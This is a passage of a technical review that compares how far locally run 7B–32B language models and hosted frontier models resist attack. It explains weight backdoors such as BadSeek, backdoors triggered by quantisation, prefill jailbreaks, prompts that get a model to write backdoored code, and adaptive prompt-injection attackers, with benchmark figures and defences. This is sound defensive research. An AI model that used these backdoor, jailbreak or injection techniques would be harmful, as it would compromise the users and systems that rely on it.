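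Clean data strengthened the poison most when it closely resembled the poisoned examples but lacked the trigger, while unrelated data weakened the effect. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset by training on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless. The study used one model size from each of two families, so its results don't show how the effect varies with model size.

### Downloading a model with a backdoor

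A supplier who controls the weights can insert a backdoor directly, without relying on a developer to collect poisoned documents. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates this with BadSeek, an altered copy of Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. When asked to write a web page, BadSeek adds a script from a domain the attacker chose. When asked to screen email for fraud, it classifies any message from that domain as safe.

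A language model processes text through a series of layers, and BadSeek's developer changed only the first. The developer trained it to pass on the internal signal it would have produced if the system prompt had contained the attacker's instruction. The later layers then followed this instruction, although it appeared nowhere in the text. Training took fewer than 100 example prompts and 30 minutes on a single graphics card. The altered model has the same architecture and runs on the same code as the original.

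Owners have no reliable way to find such a backdoor. Comparing the weights with the original shows that they changed but not what the change does, and the supplier could say it was an improvement or came from rounding. Testing the model with many prompts can miss a backdoor that works only under one system prompt. Reviewing the code the model writes helps, but the harmful part may be as small as a misspelt package name, and a developer may run the code before anyone reviews it.

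A download can also attack the computer directly. Weight files in some older formats can run code when loaded, and a model may come with its own software. Formats that store only numbers prevent weight files from running code, but they would not have stopped BadSeek.

### What checksums and provenance prove

A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents. With a secure method, any change to the file produces a different code, so if a download's code matches the one on the developer's own site, the file is the one the developer published. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular key approved the file. These checks protect against damaged downloads and against someone swapping the file on a download site.

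A matching checksum doesn't show that a model file is safe. If BadSeek's developer had published a checksum, every copy of the model would have passed. A provenance record, which documents who trained a model and on what data, lets an owner decide whom to trust and more easily avoid unknown repackagers. But an honest developer may not know that a few hundred documents in its training data are poisoned.

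Compression makes these checks harder to use. A 4-bit copy has a different checksum from the 16-bit original, so matching the repackager's checksum shows only that the owner has the repackager's file. This matters more for 32B models than for 7B ones, because gaming cards can run 32B models only as compressed copies, which often come from a third party. Owners can avoid the third party by downloading the original and compressing it themselves.

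Even that doesn't protect them if the original publisher is malicious. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) showed that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once the owner quantises it. The attack works because many weights round to the same value. If the available values are 0.1 apart, for example, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. The attacker starts with a malicious model, then trains the bad behaviour out of the full-precision version while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The published file passes safety tests, but the owner restores the bad behaviour by quantising it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a common file format for local models, and *AGENTQ* (2026) applied it to agents.

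### What 4-bit weights do to an honest model

Ordinary quantisation also changes a model's behaviour, though unintentionally. It rounds each weight to one of a few values (16 at 4 bits), and the rounding errors can affect whether the model refuses. Several studies have tested the same model with and without quantisation. In the table below, the results for the two 3B models come from Kaya (2026), *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*; those for the Qwen3 models from Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), *Jagged Robustness*; and those for the largest two models from Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. AWQ and QUIK are quantisation methods designed to preserve the most important weights.

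| Model | What the test counted | 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Harmful requests fulfilled | 56.7% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Jailbreak prompts fulfilled | 45.0% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Harmful replies continued after the tester wrote the opening words | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | Harmful requests fulfilled | 14.7% | 19.0% (AWQ: 11.0%) |
| Mistral 7B | Replies not rated safe | 15.2% | AWQ: 16.9%, QUIK: 23.6% |
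| Llama 3.1 8B | Replies not rated safe | 6.9% | AWQ: 10.5%, QUIK: 6.8% |

Most of the rates rise, but some fall, and the better method for Mistral is the worse one for Llama. The change for Qwen3 4B could be due to chance, since it was measured on 300 prompts. The rate for Qwen3 1.7B jumped, but its incoherent replies also rose from 3% to 42%, so the judge may have counted some nonsense as compliance. Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreaks but also refused more harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so quantisation did not make it better at recognising harm.

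To find out why the direction varies, Kaya replaced the rounding errors in the two 3B models with shuffled or random errors of the same size. These moved behaviour in both directions, and the average change was close to zero. Scaling the real errors up or down changed behaviour roughly in proportion, and reversing their sign appeared to reverse the effect. The outcome therefore depends on the exact pattern of errors. That pattern differs from one compressed copy to another, so an owner can't predict the outcome from the number of bits.

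An ordinary quality check doesn't predict the effect on safety either. With the rounding errors halved, Llama 3.2 3B predicted text almost as well as the original, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports much larger changes that made models less safe. In versions of Llama 3.2 1B made with AWQ and GPTQ, another 4-bit method, refusals of harmful requests fell by 62 and 68 points while a measure of answer quality rose.

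Kaya's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreaks than the original model, while Kadadekar's refused harmful requests 21 percentage points less often than the original. The two studies used different prompts as well as different copies, but a label such as "4-bit GPTQ" isn't enough to predict how a file will behave.

Both studies had better results with Q4_K_M, a 4-bit format common in llama.cpp, which runs models locally. It caused no significant shift in either of Kaya's 3B models and changed refusals by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's six models. At 8 bits, Kaya found no significant shift in any model. Changes at 4 bits are also usually modest on average. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that refusals fell by 3.6 points after correction for errors in automatic refusal detection. A shift of that size could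 explain only a small part of the gap in Pal's comparison, where the small models ran at 4 bits and the large ones ran on hosted services.

Compression can also give an attacker a new target. Agnihotri and colleagues searched for a string of text that would make the 4-bit copy of Qwen3 4B comply while the original still refused. On new requests, the gap between their compliance rates widened from 8 to 14 points, mostly because the original refused more often. The 4-bit copy's compliance rate rose by only 2 points, so this version of the attack adds little danger.

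### Whether a 32B model keeps its resistance at 4 bits

Evidence from small models suggests that larger models lose less safety when quantised. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusal rates by more than 60 points in Llama 3.2 1B, 21 to 23 points in the 3B and 12 to 16 points in Mistral 7B. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) also cites a finding by Kharinaev and colleagues that larger models behave more consistently across quantisation methods. In the paper's own tests of 7B and 8B models, safety fell most in languages other than English, so an English test may understate the loss.

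There is little direct evidence of how compression affects security at 32B. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) tested DeepSeek's 32B distillation with and without 4-bit weights and found almost identical harmfulness scores. However, the test probably used the paper's own defence, which inserts safety reminders into the model's reasoning and would hide most differences. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) included models up to 33B and found that quantised models were often better than unquantised ones at still writing correct code when prompts were altered, but that is a different skill from resisting an attacker.

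People who run agents may also compress the KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on six models, from 7B to the 47B Mixtral. At 4 bits, each model's refusal rate on harmful requests changed by less than 2 percentage points. At 3 bits, the rate fell from 94% to 48% in a 7B DeepSeek model but only from 98% to 97% in Mistral Small 24B. At 2 bits, it fell from 73% to 7% even in Mixtral, so a larger model doesn't make extreme compression safe.

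A 32B model at 4 bits therefore probably keeps most of the resistance to jailbreaks it had at 16 bits, if the quantised copy is well made. It is less clear whether it keeps its resistance to prompt injection, because these studies mostly measure refusals. An owner with 16 GB for weights can choose between an 8B model at 16 bits and a 32B model at 4 bits, but none of these studies compared the two. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which tested random changes to harmful requests, comes closest. It found that model size affected the results more than quantisation did, and that fine-tuning a model to resist attacks affected them most. Its example of a size effect compares a 0.5B model with a 1.5B one, so the ranking of these factors could differ between 8B and 32B.

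## Hosted frontier models compared with 7B to 32B models on owned hardware

Many people run models at home because they think it is safer. Migdal, writing for the company Quesma in October 2025, called this a paradox, arguing that local models keep data private but are easier to trick than hosted ones. The evidence was two attacks that got gpt-oss 20B to write harmful code.

One attack prompts the model for an ordinary web server with a small hidden surprise, which runs any code that arrives in a certain part of a web request. An attacker who knows about it can take over the server. With the most effective wording, gpt-oss 20B wrote this backdoor in 95 of 100 trials, and with other wordings it did so in 86% of 800 trials. The other attack distracts the model with a burst of silly questions to be answered instantly, then prompts it for a script with a disguised command that downloads and runs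 a program from the attacker's site. The model wrote this script 43.5% of the time, and running it gives the attacker control of the developer's machine immediately.

These are high rates for gpt-oss 20B, but Migdal had much less evidence about hosted models, having spot-checked GPT-5 only a few times. GPT-5 seemed to resist the hidden-surprise prompt, but the distraction attack also worked on it, though less often than on gpt-oss 20B. The post doesn't give the number of checks. If GPT-5 resisted the hidden-surprise prompt in all of ten checks, its true failure rate on that prompt could still be as high as 26%.

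Migdal says local models are weaker because they are smaller and less capable, but he tested only one local model, so his results can't separate the effect of size from that of training. In both published prompts, the harmful part appears in the same message as the legitimate request, as if the user wanted it. The tests therefore measured whether the model recognises malicious code, not whether it would follow the same instructions in a file written by a stranger, which is how Migdal expects real attacks to arrive.

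The programmer Simon Willison objected that the comparison matters little for security. He argued that an attacker who can feed text to even the most capable model will, with enough effort, get it to write vulnerable code, so owners should assume that any model is open to prompt injection. He agreed with Migdal that owners need extra protections that work even when the model has been compromised, such as running generated code in a sandbox.

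A lower success rate still prevents harm when the attacker isn't targeting anyone in particular. Suppose an agent reads 20 hostile pages a year, all aimed at any agent that happens to read them. If each page succeeds 5% of the time, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. At 0.5% per page, it is under 10%. The advantage shrinks against someone who keeps adapting an attack to one victim, and Willison's assumption is the right one for any action the owner couldn't undo. An owner can both choose a more resistant model and limit the damage it can do.

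### What a provider adds

Providers train their models to resist attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) describes an automated attacker that writes injections to extract sensitive information in realistic scenarios. Google fine-tuned Gemini on these injections to ignore the planted instruction and do what the user had asked. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack, which discards failed injections and refines promising ones, succeeded against an email assistant 99.8% of the time with Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% with Gemini 2.5. The two versions differ in other ways too, so this training may not explain the whole drop.

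Such training can leave gaps. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that training Claude to recognise injections in tool output made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text that a user pastes. The training changes the model's weights, so local owners also benefit from it if the developer of their open model did it.

A hosted model's filters are separate from its weights. Google uses classifiers to detect prompt injections sent to Gemini, removes suspicious links from its replies, and asks users to confirm some actions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model, one of which, Fable, has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The same weights can therefore be easier or harder to misuse depending on the product.

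A filter can also change which model answers. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, but its weights had not changed. A classifier was passing the hardest tasks to the older Opus 4.8. With Fable 5.1, the cybersecurity safeguards lowered the score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, by 5.1 points on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, so a filter meant to stop misuse can send a task to a model that is easier to hijack.

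Providers also watch for abuse. OpenAI combines trained refusals and classifiers with detection that runs after the conversation, and it applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk. This monitoring works best against users who jailbreak a model, because they need an account and leave a record. Someone who hides an instruction in a web page needs no account, because the resulting requests come from the victim's.

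A provider can respond to a new attack for all its customers at once. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, argues that no one can solve injection once and leave it alone. But the same control lets a provider change a model's behaviour without telling anyone. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, recounts that Anthropic announced hidden safeguards that would have rewritten users' prompts or steered the model's internal activity to make Fable 5 less helpful for developing frontier models. Anthropic withdrew the plan within 48 hours after strong criticism.

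Finally, a provider keeps the weights secret, so attackers can't run white-box attacks or test their attacks on an exact copy of the model. They can still query it. Handwritten attacks that break a hosted model often work on open models too, but those that break the open model Qwen3 VL rarely work on the leading hosted models.

### What running a model locally adds

With a local model, prompts and files can stay on the owner's machine, out of reach of a provider's staff and of anyone who breaks into the provider's systems. This improves privacy, but it doesn't stop an agent hijacked by prompt injection from sending those files to an attacker over the owner's internet connection.

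A downloaded model also stays the same until the owner replaces it, so test results remain valid as long as the surrounding software doesn't change either. However, a fixed model doesn't become more resistant to new attacks. Owners can attack their own model as hard as they like, while Migdal notes that similar tests on a hosted model may break the provider's terms of service.

A local model can run with no network connection. Someone using a hosted model can restrict its tools too, but must still send text to the provider. If an offline model also has no access to important files, an attacker can do little beyond making it give its owner a false answer. Of the three benefits, this isolation protects most against injection, although many agents would be useless without their tools.

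| Difference | User who jailbreaks the model | Third party who plants instructions | Supplier who tampers with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against attacks | Helps, if it covers jailbreaks | Helps, if it covers injections | Little help, since the supplier can undo it |
| Provider's filters | Help | Help, if built to detect injections | May catch some harmful output |
| Monitoring and account bans | Help | Little help | Little help |
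| Updates by the provider | Help | Help | Customer has to trust every change |
| Secret weights | Help | Some help, by preventing practice on a copy | Prevent outsiders from offering altered copies |
| Data stays local | No effect | Little help if the agent can go online | Little help if the agent can go online |
| Fixed behaviour | Easier to test, but no new protection | Easier to test, but no new protection | File can't change later, but a backdoor stays in it |
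| Tools and network cut off | No effect on harmful answers | Strong help | Strong help, except with harmful code the owner runs elsewhere |

None of these differences depends on the number of parameters. A company with enough servers could run a very large open model and still have no filters, monitoring or automatic updates.

### The same attacks on a local and a hosted model

Damianakis and Psounis provide the most useful direct comparison. They attacked Qwen3.6 35B, which has about 3B active parameters and would fit on a 32 GB gaming card when quantized to 4 bits, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a hosted model from Anthropic's lowest tier. Both models ran as agents in AgentDojo without added defences.

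Their method, AUTOPI, uses a list of 132 ways to construct an injection, such as imitating an error message or claiming authority. An attacking model writes one short line for each. If a line fails, a judge explains why and the attacker rewrites it. A variant skips the list and repeatedly rewrites AgentDojo's fixed injection. Damianakis and Psounis also ran attackers from other groups, including PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies in advance, and the trained attacker from *Climbing the Hill*. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded at least once.

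| Attack | Qwen3.6 35B (local) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (hosted) |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed injection, one attempt | 10.4% | 4.1% |
| AUTOPI, working through the list | 42.9% | 6.2% |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 5.2% |
| AUTOPI, rewriting the fixed injection | 68.2% | 6.2% |
| *Climbing the Hill* attacker | 84.1% | 5.2% |

A test that used only the fixed injection would have missed most of the difference between the models. The local model appears about two and a half times as vulnerable as Haiku under the fixed injection, but 7 to 16 times as vulnerable under adaptive attacks. Against Haiku, up to 600 further attempts per scenario broke only one or two more scenarios than the fixed injection had.

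The published fixed-injection figures probably understate the gap between Qwen and Haiku, because the two models faced different mixes of tasks. AgentDojo's office-work tasks, on which the fixed injection almost never worked, made up 59% of Qwen's scenarios and 41% of Haiku's. On the other tasks, the injection succeeded in 24.6% of scenarios for Qwen and 7.0% for Haiku. If Qwen had faced Haiku's mix, its overall rate would have been about 15%. Haiku's rate is also uncertain, because it faced a sample of only 97 scenarios, while Qwen faced almost all of AgentDojo's 949. Haiku's 4.1% represents four scenarios, and its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

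Other features of the experiment favoured Haiku. Qwen ran with reasoning off, while Haiku used its default settings. Reasoning made Qwen3 8B more secure in Jia and colleagues' tests, but by much less than the gap here. AUTOPI and PIMiner also used Qwen3.6 35B to write their attacks, and PIMiner had built its library by attacking that model. Familiarity with Qwen can't fully explain the gap, though, because it was largest for the *Climbing the Hill* attacker, which was trained on other models, including hosted ones up to GPT-5.6 Terra.

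A stronger attacker might still do better against Haiku. The AUTOPI attacker was only as capable as the local model, and Panfilov and colleagues found that jailbreaking success depends heavily on the attacker's capability. Damianakis and Psounis did not test Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 because hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

### Writing the start of the model's reply

People who control the software that runs a model can use a prefill attack, which most users of a hosted chat service can't. They write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. A refusal is then an unlikely continuation, as with the dictated openings that Wei and colleagues tested.

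In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested 50 open-weight models on 179 plainly harmful requests. They wrote 23 kinds of opening for the model's response, with five versions of each, so an attacker had 115 tries per request. For nearly all of the large recent models they highlight, at least one opening worked on close to 100% of requests. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of these, the figure was 75%, and an opening written specifically for it succeeded more often than any of the general ones.

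Detailed openings worked more often than simple agreement. A generic promise to help worked on about 20% of requests on average, while an opening that imitated an internal system message worked on 74%. Openings placed in the gpt-oss models' reasoning mostly failed, but when Struppek and colleagues left the reasoning empty and wrote the start of the final answer, the attacks worked on at least 99% of requests on both the 20B and 120B models.

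Larger models were generally no more resistant. Attack success rates were similar across sizes in most of the five families compared, and in one Qwen3 series the larger models did worse. But if 115 tries break nearly every request at every size, a small advantage for larger models wouldn't show. The results rule out a large benefit from size against a persistent attacker, but not a modest one against someone who tries a single opening.

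Like other jailbreaks, prefilling matters mainly when strangers can use the model. A host or the owner of a public chatbot can block it by refusing requests that include part of the reply, although Struppek and colleagues note that several providers' APIs accept such requests. Someone who only plants text in a web page normally can't write the start of the reply, so the study provides little evidence about indirect injection.

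### Other comparisons of open and hosted models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests how easily attackers can hijack agents. An earlier CAISI evaluation found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than the leading US models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June.

The agents worked in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. For each combination of attack goal and hiding place, CAISI chose the most effective of 31 public attacks on one set of scenarios and then tested it on another set. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated attacker that tailored its attempts to each model succeeded, but it needed more tries than against the other open models and fewer than against the US closed ones. As with AUTOPI, adaptive attacks exposed a weakness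 that a fixed list of attacks had not.

CAISI tested the US models with their providers' safeguards switched on and the open models without any, as they would run on an owner's machine. This fairly compares what customers get, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. The adaptive test also used only one attacker's goal in one type of location. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre graphics cards, so it isn't a model for home hardware.

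PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from a security company, gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and attacks them with methods based on real incidents. These are some of its results:

| Model | ASR | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
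| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 39.0% | ±6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 49.5% | ±7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open) | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The leading hosted models do much better than the open ones, but a hosted model, Grok 4.5, does worst of all. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is close to GLM-5.2's, while the rate for OpenAI's next generation is less than a quarter of Sol's. DeepSeek's two models differ by less than the margin of error, even though Pro belongs to a higher tier. The benchmark focuses on frontier models, so it gives only indirect evidence about models that fit on a gaming GPU.

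Rankings of open models also depend on the test. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open models. But in a July 2026 index by the security company F5, where higher scores mean more resistance, GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, below the 397B version of Qwen3.5 (81.13) and Claude Sonnet 5 (93.08). F5's index combines jailbreaks with prompt injection, which may explain the disagreement. F5 concludes that a model's provider, family and capability do not reliably predict its resistance.

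### Figures that developers publish

Developers now publish injection results for many of their hosted models. In the table below, the Claude Opus 5 figures come from The Decoder, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the GPT-5.6 figures from TechRepublic, all of which were reporting on system cards. Damianakis and Psounis cite the Gemini figures from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

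| Model | Test | Attempts | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software, 129 scenarios | not stated | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks from the Arena contest | up to 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer screen, no safeguards | up to 200 | 78.6% |
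| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a computer screen, with safeguards | up to 200 | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct attacks written by OpenAI's automated attacker | not stated | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | not stated | 3.77% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Adaptive attacker using any technique | up to 150 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Adaptive attacker imitating a new turn in the conversation | up to 150 | 64% |

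The results for Opus 4.6 range from 0% to 78.6% with the same weights, depending only on the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards. The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash also depend on the attacker's choice of technique. An attacker free to try any technique did worse than one limited to a single technique, presumably because it spent many attempts on methods that didn't work.

Comparing such figures with a local model's score from another test can be misleading. Gemma 3 27B had an attack success rate of 13.8% in *INFUSE*, compared with 40% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's test, but *INFUSE* used fixed attacks, while Google's attacker could adapt its approach up to 150 times per scenario. The same hosted model can also score quite differently on two benchmarks. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases on the Arena attacks and 10.0% on FrontierBreach.

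A fair comparison would test both models with the same tasks, tools, attacker, number of attempts and definition of success. It would also report the hosted model's results with and without its filters, where the provider allows this. Developers rarely include 7B to 32B models from other companies in their system cards, so an owner can't make this comparison from published figures.

Better resistance to one kind of attack doesn't necessarily mean better resistance to another. OpenAI reports that in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but those tests don't measure resistance to prompt injection.

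### How much of the gap comes from size

The difference between a 7B model at home and a hosted frontier service has three parts:

ASR(7B) − ASR(service) = [ASR(7B) − ASR(32B)] + [ASR(32B) − ASR(hosted model alone)] + [ASR(hosted model alone) − ASR(service)]

If the 7B and 32B models belong to one family, the difference in security between them is mostly due to size. The difference between the hosted model alone and the full service comes from filters and other safeguards, not size. The difference between a local 32B model and the hosted model combines the effects of training, release date and size, and the hosted model's parameter count is unknown.

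No study has measured all three parts with the same attacks, but separate tests give a rough idea of their scale:

| Change | Test | Effect on ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Larger local model | *INFUSE*, Gemma 3 12B to 27B | 4.9 points lower |
| Larger local model | *INFUSE*, Qwen2.5 14B to 32B | 4.8 points higher |
| Local model to hosted model | AUTOPI study, four adaptive attacks | 37 to 79 points lower |
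| Adding the provider's safeguards | Opus 4.6 using a computer screen, 200 attempts | 21.5 points lower |

These effects can't be added together because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. But the gap between local and hosted models is much larger than the differences within a local family, so size alone is unlikely to explain most of it.

Haiku 5.5 makes that explanation even less likely. Anthropic doesn't publish its parameter count, but the model belongs to the company's lowest tier and still resisted all four adaptive attackers. The most secure models in b3 also all had closed weights, and the best of them was an earlier Haiku. These results point to training more than size, though they don't show whether Haiku is larger than Qwen3.6 35B, or by how much.

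Size could still contribute indirectly. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer adversarial examples in training to reach the same resistance, so the same training may make a larger hosted model more resistant than a smaller one. Nobody outside the company can separate the effect of size from the effect of training without parameter counts and versions of several sizes that had the same training.

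Size may matter more in jailbreaking. In Pal's experiment, Qwen2.5 72B resisted template jailbreaks much better than the 7B model, though differences in safety training may explain part of the gap. Most people can't run a 72B model at home.

An owner who moves from a 7B model to a 32B one in the same family gets only the part of the security improvement that comes from size. In the closest available tests, larger size improved resistance to prompt injection only slightly, and in Qwen2.5 it reduced resistance.

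## How much defences change the result compared with size

Someone who can't fit a larger model in memory can add defences to the one they have. *INFUSE* tested five defences on five models, including Qwen3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 20 of its attacks on up to ten of its tasks.

The most effective defence only changes the prompt. It puts the user's task in brackets, tells the model to follow only the instructions inside them, and repeats this rule each time the agent reads something. The delimiter defence wraps everything the agent reads in markers that identify its source, and warns the model not to follow instructions inside them. In the paraphrasing defence, the model first rewrites outside text to remove anything that looks like a command. The other two defences use 8B guard models, which replace text they classify as malicious with a placeholder.

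| Defence | Mean ASR on the hard subset | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | |
| Explicit instructions | 14.3% | 43.9 points lower |
| Delimiters | 25.7% | 32.5 points lower |
| Paraphrasing | 41.9% | 16.3 points lower |
| Llama Guard | 44.0% | 14.2 points lower |
| Qwen Guard | 43.8% | 14.4 points lower |

The defences' effect on task completion varied by model. Gemma 3 12B's completion rate fell by 16.9 percentage points with explicit instructions and by 18.3 with delimiters. Explicit instructions raised the rate by 8.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 42.4 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Paraphrasing slightly raised the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 14B.

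The 43.9-point reduction is not directly comparable with the 4.9 points that separate Gemma 3 12B from the 27B, because the reduction was measured on a subset of tasks and the gap on the full benchmark. The researchers chose the subset's tasks because agents were most vulnerable on them, and a defence's effect can only be measured where attacks would otherwise succeed. The average ASR across the full benchmark was 19.6%, so a 43.9-point reduction would be impossible there. Comparing proportions is a little fairer. The explicit instructions removed about three quarters of successful attacks on the subset, and the larger Gemma had about a quarter fewer than the smaller one on the full benchmark. Even these proportions may not carry over to other tasks, because a defence can affect easy and hard attacks differently. Four of the five models were also tested on only seven of the ten tasks under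 the prompt-based defences.

Nobody rewrote the attacks to get around the new prompt. An attacker who knew the prompt's wording could, for example, imitate the end of the bracketed task.

### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Developers can also build the defence into the weights. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) added a separate message type for outside data and trained models not to follow instructions in it. In one example, the user asks for a recipe, and the data contains the word "Omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The model should give an omelette recipe and ignore the question.

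Each training example pairs a good response, which does the user's task, with a bad one, which follows the injection. Training minimises

−log σ(β × [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))])

where π is the probability that the model being trained gives to a response, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, β is 0.1, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). At the start π equals π₀, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the good response twice as likely and the bad one a thousandth as likely, the loss falls to 0.38.

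An earlier version of the method, SecAlign, always put the injection at the end of the data, so models learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, that could be the user's request. Chen and colleagues put about half the injections at the beginning instead, which raised a 70B Llama model's task completion on AgentDojo from 15.5% to 84.5%. They also had each model write its own example responses, so that training would not push it towards another model's style.

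| Model | AgentDojo ASR, before and after training | Tasks completed without an attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4%, 0.7% | 43.3%, 42.3% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 26.7%, 2.2% | 89.7%, 87.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.7%, 1.9% | 59.8%, 84.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B, 17B active) | 4.9%, 1.2% | 56.7%, 54.6% |

The 70B model's large gain in completed tasks is unusual. The original model often failed to call a tool or got stuck repeating calls, and the training happened to fix this.

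*INFUSE* independently tested the released 8B and 70B versions on 400 combinations of task and attack. Training lowered the attack success rate from 25.8% to 11.5% at 8B and from 29.6% to 7.8% at 70B. The larger model improved more, which fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models need fewer adversarial examples.

The training reduced task completion more at 8B. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the 8B version completed 29.9% of AgentDojo's clean tasks, compared with 40.2% for the original Llama model. *PISmith* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, left the 8B version out of its AgentDojo tests because that version completed too few tasks.

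### When more training attacks help less

Developers often collect attacks for training a defence by running an automated attacker and keeping every injection that works. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that training on a larger collection can produce a weaker defence. They ran two trained attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3 4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

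They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three new attacks. The most successful attack had an ASR of 47.5% against the copy trained on PISmith's injections and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the gap is 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40. If the tasks were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 10.6 percentage points, so a 20-point gap narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The researchers tried three other combinations of model and training method. PISmith's collection did worse in two of them and better in one, but only by one or two tasks each time. The experiment shows that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence, but it is weak evidence that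 it makes the defence worse.

He and colleagues suggest that once an attacker finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it keeps rewording that trick. Their own attacker gets an extra reward for successful injections that use a new strategy. It produced the largest collection, 8,299 injections, and the same reinforcement learning on that collection lowered the ASR to 20%. The problem therefore seems to be repetition rather than the number of attacks.

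Their full method, PIPETTE, also trains the agent to check, before it acts, whether the last thing it read contains an instruction and whether each planned action serves the user's request. When the researchers used a simpler method, training Llama 3.1 8B to imitate good responses to RL-Hammer's attacks, its completion rate on tasks without attacks fell from 40.2% to 15.5%. PIPETTE avoided this drop, with a completion rate of 41.2%.

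### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

Other defences assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and limit its effects. In CaMeL, designed by Debenedetti and colleagues, one model writes a program from the user's request before either model reads any outside data. A second model reads the data but has no tools and can only return values to the program. An injected sentence therefore can't add a step that sends a file. It can still supply a false value to an existing step, so CaMeL also tracks where each value came from and restricts its use.

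This works poorly when the right next step depends on what the agent reads. In *SecureGARD*, Xiong, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDyn, a benchmark with many such tasks, and it completed none of them. Their own system lets the agent change its plan but checks every action. It translates each tool call into a general type, such as sending an email, and looks up what that type requires, such as a verified recipient. If the requirement is missing, the agent can look for evidence, but a statement in an email doesn't count.

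| Agent's model | Defence | AgentDojo: ASR | AgentDojo: clean tasks completed | AgentDyn: ASR | AgentDyn: clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 27.3% | 67.4% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | CaMeL | 0.7% | 30.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | SecureGARD | 0% | 58.8% | 0% | 20.0% |
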